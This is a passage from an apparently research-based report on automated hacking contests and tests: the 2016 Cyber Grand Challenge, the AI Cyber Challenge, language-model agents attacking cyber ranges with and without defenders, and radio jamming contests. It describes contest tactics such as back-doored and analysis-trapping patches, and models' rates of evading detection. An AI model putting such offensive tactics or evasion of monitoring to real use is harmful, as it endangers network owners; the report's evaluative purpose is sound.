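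When Mayhem found a flaw within seconds, it patched the program, because its rivals would probably find the flaw too. Alex Rebert, who led Mayhem's team, explains this rule in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, an episode of a podcast that ForAllSecure produces. Brumley adds that if a patch made a program 5% slower, it could be better to keep the original, flawed version unless someone seemed to be attacking it. According to Team Shellphish, Mayhem patched only ten programs.

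Price and colleagues describe three other patching strategies without naming the teams. One system generally replaced a program only after signs of a successful attack, but it never revised a broken replacement because its builders had, at the last minute, removed the code for doing so. Another replaced all but three of its programs, and a third replaced half of them, apparently whether or not anyone was attacking.

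### A winner that stopped playing

The final scores come from Team Shellphish, which also counted how many programs each system exploited and how many of that system's services its rivals exploited at least once.

| System | Score | Programs it exploited | Own services exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
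| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

Mayhem won the Cyber Grand Challenge although it did almost nothing in the second half. Its builders noticed the failure when its traffic stopped, because it normally sent at least a dummy attack every round. They could see that the machine was still drawing power, but the rules didn't let them touch it.

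A pseudonymous analyst, fuzyll (2016), extracted each system's score for every round from DARPA's data and compared it with the score of an imaginary system that never attacked or patched. Mayhem earned about 11,800 points more than the imaginary system in the first 50 rounds. In the last 46 it earned about 270 fewer, and the two scored the same for 24 rounds in a row. Xandra, the runner-up, gained only about 1,500 points on Mayhem in those last 46 rounds, so leaving its services unattended was nearly enough for Mayhem to keep the lead it had built.

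Xandra exploited only four programs but defended well. Its builders, Nguyen-Tuong, Melski and colleagues, report that it ranked first for security, second for availability and fourth for evaluation. GrammaTech, one of the two organisations behind the system, says in *The Cyber Grand Challenge* that Xandra found its exploits quickly. An early exploit earned points in more rounds, which helps explain how so few exploited programs could earn so many points.

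Mechanical Phish exploited the most programs and had the fewest of its own exploited, but came third. Team Shellphish estimates that its system lost about 17,000 points to downtime after patching. The system patched 78 programs, then withdrew ten patches because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. Tests before the contest had suggested that under 2% of patches would fail in these ways.

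The worst loss came when a patch to one program seemed to slow down all the others that Mechanical Phish had patched. The system then withdrew every patch, which caused another round of downtime for each program. By fuzyll's figures, its score fell from 2,792 points in one round to 1,048 in the next. Over three rounds it earned about 4,900 fewer points than the imaginary system that did nothing.

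Measurement error may explain some of the differences between teams. Team Shellphish compared availability scores in each program's first round, before anyone could have installed a patch, so the scores should have been equal. Instead, the averages ranged from 98.2% for Mechanical Phish to 99.9% for Jima. Team Shellphish calculated that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest teams' measurements would have changed the difference between them by about 3.2%. This is larger than the gap between second and third place, but too small to have changed Mayhem's win.

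### How a system that did nothing could come third

The imaginary system would have finished third. The 82 programs were in play for a total of 1,422 program-rounds, counting one for each program in each round. In 259 of these, or 18%, at least one competitor exploited at least one other. If each of those exploits would also have worked against a system that never patched, and its services otherwise worked perfectly, its score would have been

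1,422 × 200 − 259 × 100 = 258,500.

Team Shellphish made a similar calculation and got 255,678. They assumed that once an exploit had worked against anyone, it would keep working against the idle system for as long as the program stayed in play, while fuzyll counted only the rounds in which an exploit succeeded against someone. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the estimates. Both estimates put the idle system in third place.

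Patching everything could have beaten doing nothing if the patches had been perfect and installed before any attack. Replacing all 82 programs would then have lost 16,400 points to downtime and left 268,000, about 9,500 more than doing nothing. Patching only the 20 exploited programs, after two rounds of attack on each, would have left 276,400. These totals exclude points for attack. They suggest that bad patches, as well as needless ones, kept Mechanical Phish from outscoring an idle system.

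Doing nothing worked only because the attackers were weak. If they had exploited services in 70% of program-rounds, the idle system would have scored about 185,000. If all seven systems had been idle, any one of them could have won by finding a single exploit.

### Replaying Mechanical Phish's choices

Several researchers recalculated the contest with a different strategy for Mechanical Phish. The table compares their results with its actual score.

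| Strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything, as it actually did | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Follow the strategy from Bao and colleagues' model | 268,543 | 2nd |
| Patch only what it had exploited, after attacking | 271,506 | 1st |

Team Shellphish calculated the scores for never patching and for patching after attacking. The second strategy is based on the idea that if Mechanical Phish could exploit a program, other systems probably could too, either by finding the flaw themselves or by capturing the exploit from the attack. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues say the team had considered this strategy but decided, only a few hours before the contest, to patch everything.

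Bao and colleagues used their game model to decide when to attack and patch. They treated each program as a separate game between Mechanical Phish and a single opponent representing all six rivals, and estimated the players' abilities from the first 15 rounds. In the replay, they initially assumed that patches carried no penalty. After the first round of patching, they used the measured penalty instead, which let them withdraw patches that weren't worth keeping.

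In a second test, Bao and colleagues estimated the players' abilities from the first 80 rounds and replayed the rest of the game. The model's strategy raised Mechanical Phish's score on five of the eleven programs in play and lowered it on none, which increased its total from 38,599 to 40,733.

The model's result is better evidence of what a machine could have worked out during play than the best rule's result, because Team Shellphish identified that rule after seeing how the contest had gone, though they had thought of it beforehand. But the replay hardly tests the model's main idea, planning several moves ahead, because Bao and colleagues calculated the equilibrium for the current round only. They did this because the contest wasn't zero-sum, meaning one side's gain didn't equal the other's loss. A simpler program that noticed when patches lost points might have done nearly as well.

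### Would the rivals have behaved the same way?

All these calculations assume that the rivals would have made the same moves whatever Mechanical Phish did, which is a strong assumption in a contest designed to let machines respond to each other. Bao and colleagues state it explicitly when they ask whether their model would improve the score if the other players didn't change their actions.

Team Shellphish compare their new total with their rivals' actual scores, but those scores might have changed even if the rivals had made the same decisions. With fewer patches, Mechanical Phish would have been easier to attack, and each extra successful attack would have earned about 33 points for an attacker whose own service was sound. Team Shellphish's best strategy beats Mayhem by only 1,464 points, so 44 extra successful attacks by Mayhem would have cancelled the win. The improvement over Mechanical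 Phish's actual score is much larger, at 17,054 points, and is therefore safer evidence that the patching strategy was a mistake.

Both calculations for an idle system could also miss attacks that never happened. If every real opponent had already patched a flaw, a rival might have held back an exploit that would have worked against a system that never patched. Team Shellphish think this was rare because Mayhem had patched so little. fuzyll says rerunning all the submitted exploits could settle the question but would take a lot of work.

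The general lesson about patching follows from the scoring rule, the low rate of exploitation and the penalty for downtime, not from the exact replay scores. Replaying old moves can't show how well any strategy would have done against rivals that learned to exploit it.

### Decoys, back doors and slower rivals

The teams had little reason to make their machines hold back attacks. Attempts carried no penalty, even when they failed, and each system could make up to ten per round against each rival's copy of a service. In Bao and colleagues' model, the risk that an opponent will capture an exploit can be a reason not to attack. Team Shellphish had considered this risk, but their system couldn't reliably detect whether a victim had already found the flaw, so it attacked as early and as often as possible.

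Some systems attacked even when they had no working exploit. Mayhem sent rivals inputs that only crashed a program, to try to make them waste time and points on a patch. Useless traffic could also hide real attacks. This approach backfired for at least one other team, whose system twice replaced a working exploit with a generic one that failed.

Teams could use their own patches against rivals in several ways. One team added a decoy flaw to most of its replacement programs. The flaw was easy to find, but nobody could reach it during the contest. Price and colleagues report that several opponents attacked it, so the decoy diverted effort from real flaws.

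Several teams also hid back doors in their patched programs to discourage rivals from copying a patch instead of writing their own. A team could use its back door to exploit any rival that ran its version. No rival installed a back-doored program in the final, which might mean that the threat worked or that few systems were designed to copy patches.

Another team designed attacks that kept using up a rival's processing power after they had scored, to slow the rival's other services and so reduce its availability score. The organisers had limited the number of attacks to prevent disruption by volume, but they hadn't anticipated that a single successful attack could have a similar effect. Price and colleagues didn't measure how much this changed the scores.

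They found no evidence that any system exploited a flaw that another had accidentally introduced in a patch. This is weak evidence that the patches were safe, because rivals may hardly have looked for such flaws. Mechanical Phish's patches contained features meant to disrupt analysis, and one of them froze the organisers' display. Team Shellphish expected similar traps from others, so it didn't risk running its more demanding analysis on rivals' patches, and it knew of no team that did. The rule that made patches public was meant to let systems learn from each other, but it gave teams a reason to make their patches dangerous to study.

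### One exchange over several rounds

Human designers had prepared most of these tricks before the contest began, after reading the rules and anticipating what rival designers might do. A machine that places the same decoy in nearly every program is following its designers' plan rather than responding to an opponent.

The best evidence of machines responding to each other is an exchange described in *DARPA CGC Recap* (Wiens, 2017), a mailing-list post by someone who helped analyse the contest. One system exploited a service. The defending system installed a patch in the shortest time the rules allowed, and the attacker changed its exploit to get around the patch. But the changed exploit was easier to recognise in network traffic, and the defender stopped it with a simple filter. According to Wiens, the whole exchange took less time than very good human hackers would need just to exploit the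 original flaw.

This looks like co-adaptation over several moves, but Wiens stresses that nobody knows why the systems acted as they did. The patch came from a standard set of protections that the defending team applied to some of its programs, so the timing may have been partly luck. Some of the designers couldn't explain their own systems' decisions, because the systems kept too few records or because it was hard to tell which part had started an action. Both systems could also have followed fixed rules throughout, without learning anything about each other.

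In the same discussion, the security researcher Dave Aitel also points out that one can't tell from the data which exploits a system discovered and which it copied, because each system could see the attacks made against it. Exploit reuse is central to Bao and colleagues' model, yet it is unclear how often it happened in the contest they used as their case study.

### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem competed against 14 human teams at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. LegitBS, the group that ran the contest, had adapted the game to the machines' format. Mayhem came last with 72,047 points (LegitBS, 2016). The next team up scored 73,368, and the winner, PPP, scored 113,555. Mayhem was ahead of some human teams at many points during the game.

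Mike Walker, who managed the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, had predicted before the DEF CON game that any finish other than last would be shocking for Mayhem. Members of Mayhem's team give some of the reasons in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?* (Vamosi), a second episode of the podcast. The machines' final had used dozens of programs, many of them fairly easy, while DEF CON used about a dozen at most, all of them hard. A machine therefore gained less at DEF CON from being able to work on many programs at once.

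The network records in the human contest also reversed the sender and receiver, which made things worse for Mayhem. Human players noticed and corrected for this, but Mayhem couldn't interpret the traffic until Rebert spent a night fixing its software. The score therefore understates what Mayhem might have done with correct data. It also doesn't reflect fully independent play, since people repaired Mayhem during the contest.

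Mayhem surprised its opponents at least once. PPP had found a minor flaw but thought it would be very difficult to exploit. While one of its best players was still working on the flaw, Mayhem used it against the team. PPP and other teams also copied some of Mayhem's patches, which was safe because a PPP member who had worked on Mayhem knew that its patches contained no back doors. Brumley contrasts the machine's precision and capacity for brute force with people's intuition about where to look.

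Shellphish tried to combine these strengths. It was the only team to qualify for both contests, and it brought Mechanical Phish to DEF CON to work alongside its human players. The machine recorded how people interacted with a program and used those recordings as starting points for its own search, which let it reach parts of the program it couldn't reach alone. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the machine building on human input.

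The combined team still finished only tenth of 15. No second Shellphish team played without the machine, so how much the pairing helped can't be judged from its placing. Rebert likewise notes that when any hybrid team does well, it is hard to tell whether the people or the system deserve the credit. The share of flaws found through human input is more direct evidence of a benefit, though the figure comes from the team that built the machine. These results are for systems from 2016, long before language models could write exploits.

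### What the organisers learned about scoring

Price and colleagues attribute much of the machines' behaviour to what the score rewarded. The qualifying round used a similar formula, but the organisers tested each replacement program with their own attacks, and a system scored nothing if it failed to stop any of them. In the final, only attacks by competitors counted. The table compares four strategies under both sets of rules. It shows scores before multiplication by 100, leaves out downtime, and assumes a two-player final in which the other player does nothing.

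| Strategy | Qualifying round | Final against one idle rival |
|---|---|---|
| Attack and defend | 4 | 4 |
| Defend only | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 |

The organisers made the change because they expected competitors to keep modifying their programs, and attacks written in advance would probably have stopped working after the first round. But Price and colleagues now think that including such attacks would have made defence more worthwhile and better shown the systems' ability to patch.

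fuzyll agrees that the missing attacks help explain why an idle system could do so well, but still considers the design sound. On this view, the idle system's success mainly reflects how hard the problem was and how unfinished the machines were. The low number of exploits supports that interpretation. It is also a reason to include the organisers' own attacks, because otherwise a test of defence is only as demanding as the attackers who happen to enter.

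The penalties for slow or oversized patches didn't work as intended either. Price and colleagues meant them to discourage general-purpose protections and encourage targeted repairs. They had also padded the small programs with unnecessary data and calculations, because even a tiny patch would otherwise have increased size or running time by a large percentage. Teams realised that they could remove the padding and use the freed space and running time for general protections. Many replacement programs used fewer resources than the originals.

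Another penalty discouraged network filters. The organisers based it partly on elapsed time, which varies with many things besides the filter. Team Shellphish say that all but two teams avoided filters because they couldn't predict the penalty. A filter ended the exchange Wiens describes, so this rule may have prevented other exchanges like it. Price and colleagues advise future organisers not to use elapsed time as a measure.

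The organisers also regret keeping the details of the performance score secret. They had wanted to stop teams from gaming it, and held practice sessions so that teams could learn its effects. Team Shellphish recall that these sessions began without warning and usually lasted about 30 minutes, enough for only five rounds. As a result, some teams misjudged how the organisers would score their patches, and no one could correct the machines once the final began.

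## Tests on targets that do not respond: the AI Cyber Challenge and automated penetration testing

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, was DARPA's next contest for cyber reasoning systems. Its seven finalists searched real open-source software for flaws and repaired them, but they couldn't attack each other or each other's patches. In most recent tests of automated hacking, a program attacks a network that nobody is defending. Both kinds of test use static targets, so how far their results apply to a live contest depends on what the missing attacker or defender would have done.

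### Repair without rivals

Forty-two teams entered the challenge, which DARPA ran with ARPA-H, a US health research agency. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the August 2025 final from its database, the finalists' code and discussions with the organisers. The seven systems ran for 142.7 hours without human help. Each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, which the machines of 2016 lacked.

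The scored challenges drew on 24 projects, including Wireshark, a network traffic analyser with 4.9 million lines of code. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole project in some challenges and six hours to examine a recent change in others. The organisers planted 63 flaws. They based most of them on old flaws but wrote them by hand, so that the planted versions would not already be in language models' training data.

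| Submission | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Proof: an input that triggers the flaw | 2 |
| Patch | 6 |
| Verdict on whether another tool's warning is genuine | 1 |
| Bundle: a statement of which submissions concern the same flaw | 4, or 7 if it includes a warning |

Proofs, patches and verdicts lost value over time. Each earned its maximum multiplied by

0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time),

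so a patch was worth 6 points at the start and 3 at the deadline. A wrong bundle lost as many points as a correct one would have gained.

A system that immediately proved a flaw earned 2 points. If it also patched the flaw and bundled the patch with the proof, it earned 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points, six times as much. Programme manager Carney's slides from the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, list "Patching is worth more than finding" among the contest's principles.

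This scoring removed most of the strategic choices that had mattered in 2016, when a patch cost a round of downtime and often wasn't worth installing. In the AI Cyber Challenge a correct patch had no such cost, and waiting only reduced its value. The main decision left was how certain to be before submitting. For each challenge, the organisers multiplied a system's points by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Three teams deliberately delayed patches for flaws that they hadn't managed to trigger, because those patches were more likely to be wrong.

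The systems affected one another only through patch testing. The organisers tested each patch against their own proofs of the flaw it was meant to fix and against every team's, so one system's discovery could expose another's faulty patch. But no system could study a rival's patch and design an input to get around it.

### Why the published results differ

The seven systems found 54 planted flaws between them and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, compared with two hours in the semifinal a year earlier.

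Carney's slides give success rates of 77% for finding flaws and 61% for patching them, based on the organisers' initial count of 70 planted flaws. The organisers later corrected the count to 63, which raised the rates to 86% and 68%. DARPA's announcement describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities "identified", but it is the share of all 63 flaws that were patched (43). The systems patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found. All these rates count a flaw as found or patched if any of the seven systems succeeded, so they overstate what an organisation could expect from a single system.

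Counts of the real flaws the systems found by accident also vary. DARPA announced 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues count 25, with patches for 12. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers who checked the findings after the contest reproduced 27. Some of these were not security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect errors of any kind when processing a file, so an input that only causes an error doesn't count as a vulnerability there.

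The most widely quoted cost, about $152, also needs careful interpretation. DARPA's announcement calls it the cost per competition task and compares it with bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws. The slides define it as the cost per successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle, so one repaired flaw could count as three successes. The slides also put total spending at $359,000, enough for about 2,360 successes at $152 each. Seven systems that each proved, patched and bundled all 63 planted flaws would have had only 1,323 successes, so the 2,360 probably include many repeated submissions for the same flaws.

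Team Atlanta's spending gives a better estimate of what a repair cost. The team, which won the competition, spent about $103,000, using 87% of its cloud budget and 59% of its language-model credit. It correctly bundled proof of a flaw with a patch 34 times, so each flaw found and repaired cost about $3,000. A team using its own money might have spent less.

### A contest decided by breakdowns

| Team | Score | Accurate submissions | Notable failure |
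|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | Unavailable for one project's Java challenges |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | No activity after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | No activity after the fourth phase |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | Bursts of invalid patches |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | A configuration fault |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | A fault in submitting patches |
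| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | Crashed after running out of resources |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided the ranking. The evidence for stability is strong, because Team Atlanta, although already ahead late in the second phase, built most of its lead after its closest competitors had stopped working. Mayhem won in 2016 despite a similar breakdown because that contest's rules still awarded points for doing nothing, whereas a system that stopped in 2025 earned no more points.

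Penalties for inaccurate submissions changed the ranking only by moving Theori from second to third. Without penalties, Theori would have scored 227 and finished ahead of Trail of Bits. Its 16.3-point penalty reduced its prize from $3 million to $1.5 million. Shellphish had the most accurate submissions but came fifth.

To see how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues also tried basic techniques on them. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones make it fail. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. A simple patching agent repaired 31, and Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, repaired 33. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at a combined cost of $341.

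Zhang and colleagues infer that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have placed in the top three. But their tests were easier than the contest. They pointed the fuzzer at the right part of each program and gave the patching agents an input that triggered the flaw. A finalist had to search up to 55 entry points in one project and divide its computers among many challenges. Doing this well is part of the engineering skill that the researchers found decisive, so even a system that used only basic techniques would be hard to make reliable. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which helped build the winning system.

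The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java programs, and the researchers mostly credit language models for this. Some of these flaws appeared only when the input followed a complicated file format. Random changes rarely produce such a format, but a language model can work it out from the code.

### Patches that nobody tried to get around

Claude Code produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 of the planted flaws. Two people then reviewed the patches by hand and rejected Claude Code's repairs for 20 of those flaws and the simple agent's repairs for 26 of 57. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others closed one route to the flaw but left another open.

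An attacker who read such a patch might find the remaining route, much as attackers apparently got around Microsoft's first SharePoint patch. The contest tested patches only with inputs that the systems and organisers had created to demonstrate the original flaw. These tests would catch some incomplete repairs, but they are easier to pass than an attack by an opponent who has seen the patch. The 43 successful patches are therefore good evidence that machines can repair flaws in real software, but weaker evidence that the repairs would survive an attack.

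Two teams briefly fuzzed their own patched programs, which partly made up for the lack of an attacker. One of them, Shellphish, submitted only accurate patches, compared with 84% accuracy for Team Atlanta and 23% for All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain. Zhang and colleagues caution that Shellphish also filtered its patches strictly and may have patched easier flaws. They suggest that future contests let systems attack their competitors' patches, which would bring back part of the 2016 format.

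### What became of the systems

All seven teams released their code, but more than six months after the final, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for a cloud service that the organisers have since shut down. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Four of the seven teams published a version or a guide for running their system locally, so "largely unusable" fits some systems better than others.

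Chin and colleagues built OSS-CRS, a common platform that runs on an ordinary machine and caps each system's spending, and moved Atlantis onto it. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, announced in April 2026 that it would host the platform (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*).

Woeste reports that Team Atlanta has used the platform to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, and that maintainers have fixed nine of the flaws. The system from All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of these flaws and patched 36. These results are in some ways more convincing than the contest scores, because nobody planted the flaws and maintainers judged the reports. But the results don't show how quickly attackers could find the same flaws or how long users take to install the fixes.

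### From attack plans to language-model agents

Automated penetration testing uses software to carry out authorised attacks on a network and find its weaknesses. Early research treated it as a problem of planning under uncertainty. The program has incomplete information about what each machine is running, so it assigns a probability to each possibility, updates the probabilities after every observation and chooses the action with the best expected result.

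Suppose an exploit has a 40% chance of working on a machine. Success earns 10 points, and each attempt deducts 5. Trying the exploit immediately yields 0.4 × 10 − 5 = −1 point on average, so the program shouldn't try. But suppose it can first run a scan that deducts 1 point and reveals whether the exploit will work. If it then tries only exploits that will work, it gains 0.4 × (10 − 5) − 1 = 1 point on average, so scanning is worthwhile.

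This calculation assumes that the scan changes nothing. If there is a probability d that the scan alerts a defender who immediately fixes the flaw, and the program can tell that this has happened, its expected gain becomes

2 × (1 − d) − 1.

Once d exceeds 50%, scanning also loses points, so the best choice is to leave the machine alone, but a planner designed for a static network would still scan it.

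Reinforcement learning let programs discover plans through practice instead of calculating them from a model of the network, but the results transferred poorly from simulators to real systems. Language models can type real commands and read the output. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) traces their progress from assistants such as PentestGPT to agents that carry out many steps independently. Success rates on hacking puzzles that require finding a hidden piece of text, called a flag, rose from 6% to over 75% in twenty months.

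In December 2025 researchers compared agents with professional penetration testers on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that one multi-agent system, ARTEMIS, outperformed nine of the ten human testers. Because people and agents worked on the same real network, the ranking is better evidence of practical skill than a puzzle score. But it only compares ARTEMIS with those ten people. A security team actively trying to remove intruders might have stopped ARTEMIS and all ten people, or stopped ARTEMIS sooner if its activity was easier to detect.

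Such tests are usually meant to find weaknesses before an attacker does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using language models to look for configuration mistakes in a copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several. A static target suits this purpose because the owner wants a list of faults to repair, and a defender who interrupted the search would only shorten the list.

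### Cyber ranges with nobody on guard

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, became the first model to complete it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a newer version succeeded in six, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

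By the summer several models could do this. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to let anyone download it. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the most reliable completed the range in seven of ten attempts.

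A full-length attempt is cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the downloadable GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these attempts completed the attack, so these prices are not the cost of a successful one. DeepSeek's model also didn't get as far as the others.

Both institutes state that the range has no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The range also contains a route its builders put there for the attacker to find. Models could therefore do better on it than on a real network for two separate reasons.

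AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, removes one of them: it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. A full-length, unsuccessful attempt by Claude Opus on the easier range cost more.

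The result is strong evidence that models no longer need a prepared route. Its main limitation is that no security team was watching. Thesis9 also mentions a setup error that gave the model a head start, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version. The missing safeguards matter much less for judging the model's ability than for predicting what an ordinary user could do.

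Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, ran tests on real products without planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed 86 of 226 tasks, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including a database system. But it completed none of the tasks in the hardest group and did not succeed against any fully hardened target. When it successfully attacked the part of a browser that runs web-page code, the test setup had disabled the sandbox that normally contains such an attack.

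These targets don't react to an attack, but their makers built defences into them. The results therefore suggest that a network that has been hardened well enough beforehand can resist current models without responding to them.

### Adding a defender to the same network

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues directly tested the effect of a defender by running a language-model attacker on several ranges, first alone and then against language-model defenders that could strengthen the machines, watch for intruders and respond. The table shows how much the attacker captured. For the first two networks, it gives the result against the best defensive arrangement.

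| Network | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | All flags | No flags |
| 30 machines | All flags | No flags |
| Military intelligence exercise | 16 machines | No machines |
| Company network of 13 machines | 11 machines | About 6 machines |

On the company network, the defender also slowed the attacker by a factor of three. Differences between ranges can't explain these large effects, because the networks were the same with and without the defender. An attacker's success on an undefended range can therefore greatly overstate how well it would do against a capable defender.

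The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from responding to the attacker. Defenders began by hardening the machines, which took between 3 and 15 minutes on the 6- and 30-machine networks. An attacker might have failed against the hardened network even if the defender had stopped there. A third condition, with hardening but no further response, would have separated the two effects. The result would matter in practice because an owner can harden a network once, whereas responding takes constant attention.

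The defenders also had advantages that real ones may lack. In one setup, a single agent had full control of every machine and could change them all at once. The researchers scored the contests by flags captured or machines taken, so a defender could protect the network by making it unusable and lose no points. In the Swedish trial, which counted such disruption, most of the automated defenders did more harm than good.

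A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker on the company network ten times faster than the larger model did, but still failed to contain it. It never changed the stolen passwords and it locked itself out of machines, so the attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. On the 6- and 30-machine networks, alias2-mini did as well as the larger model.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that a cyber range with defenders will stay challenging as models improve, because both attacker and defender will gain. An earlier contest in which language-model agents attacked and defended at once lends this some support, since it found no statistically significant difference between the two sides' performance. But the same improvement in a model could help one role much more than the other, since Alias2-mini was nearly useless as an attacker and quite good as a defender on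 simple networks. Most of the researchers making the argument also work for companies with an interest in it, including Alias Robotics and a supplier of cyber ranges.

Tests of defenders, like tests of attackers, can use an opponent that does not adapt. Frydman and colleagues judged new defences against a replayed attack that never changed, which made the defender's task easier. They partly offset this by giving the attacker a valid password and the locations of valuable files in advance.

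### How quickly do real networks respond?

A static range may still be a fair model of many real networks. Verizon reports a median of 43 days to fully fix a vulnerability, almost 200 times as long as the fastest attack on Zero Energy, so very few organisations would patch anything during such an attack. Small organisations may have nobody watching for intruders at night, or at all. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

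The disagreement is largely about time. Suppose a security team has the same chance of noticing and removing an intruder in every hour of an attack, and would take m hours on average. The chance that an attack lasting t hours finishes first is

e^(−t/m).

For an attack of 5.3 hours, this gives:

| Average time to remove an intruder | Chance that the attack finishes first |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5% |
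| 6 hours | 41% |
| 1 day | 80% |
| 2 weeks | 98% |

A test on a static range is nearly right if defenders take two weeks to respond, but almost worthless as a forecast if they take an hour. The same result can therefore be worrying for one organisation and misleading for another. Testers could report both cases by recording when each attack would first have triggered an alarm.

An attacker that knows someone is watching would also behave differently. It might work more slowly to avoid notice, which gives the defender more time, or skip useful but noisy steps, as in the scanning example. AISI's study *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models got further each time the researchers multiplied their computing budget, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can use that budget freely on a static range, because the network doesn't become harder to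 attack over time, but some of the extra attempts would alert an active defender.

Irregular's tests suggest that models have improved less at avoiding detection than at attacking. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. The three groups contained 22 tasks altogether, so the tests could have missed a modest improvement in evasion. If the pattern holds on larger tests, scores on undefended test networks will rise faster than the danger to monitored networks.

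## Radio contests, equipment trials and jamming in war

Radios that share a band constantly affect one another because each one's signal interferes with the rest, unlike a network on an undefended test range, which stays the same however long an attack lasts. Between 2013 and 2019, DARPA ran two contests in which teams' radios competed for the same spectrum, and it also paid companies to build jammers that learn. The war in Ukraine has since tested jamming on a far larger scale, though the public record is much less precise.

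### From jamming rivals to sharing with them

Ninety teams registered for the Spectrum Challenge. Eighteen competed in a preliminary event in September 2013 and 15 in the final in March 2014. They all used the same radio hardware in a laboratory at Rutgers University, so only their software differed. DARPA's *Spectrum Challenge Preliminary Event Showcases Robust Radio Techniques* (2013) describes two tournaments. In the competitive one, two teams raced to deliver files and could jam each other. In the cooperative one, three teams had to share a band without agreeing beforehand how.

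Teams in the DARPA Spectrum Challenge were allowed to jam each other. IEEE Spectrum's *Radio Wrestlers Fight It Out at the DARPA Spectrum Challenge* reports that in September the interference was sometimes so heavy that neither team got anything through. DARPA then made changes to reduce the interference, and fewer teams tried to jam their rivals in March. The teams had also rebuilt their radios. Yiftach Eisenberg, who ran the contest, said that the September designs had no spectrum sensing or feedback, while many of the March designs could sense the band and adapt in real time.

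| Tournament | Winner, September 2013 | Winner, March 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | MarmotE (Vanderbilt University) | Efficient Spectrum (independent) |
| Cooperative | WSL-NEU (Northeastern University) | Tennessee Tech Telecom |

Neither September winner took a prize in March. MarmotE's leader had said that the first event "dramatically changed our thinking" about cooperation, according to Defense One's *Spectrum Challenge* (2014). The radios adapted during matches of a few minutes, but the larger changes came from people who spent six months redesigning them. With so few matches, luck may also explain some of the change in winners.

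DARPA's *Spectrum Challenge Final Event Helps Pave the Way* (2014) gives the cooperative score as

own packets delivered + packets delivered by the better of the two other teams.

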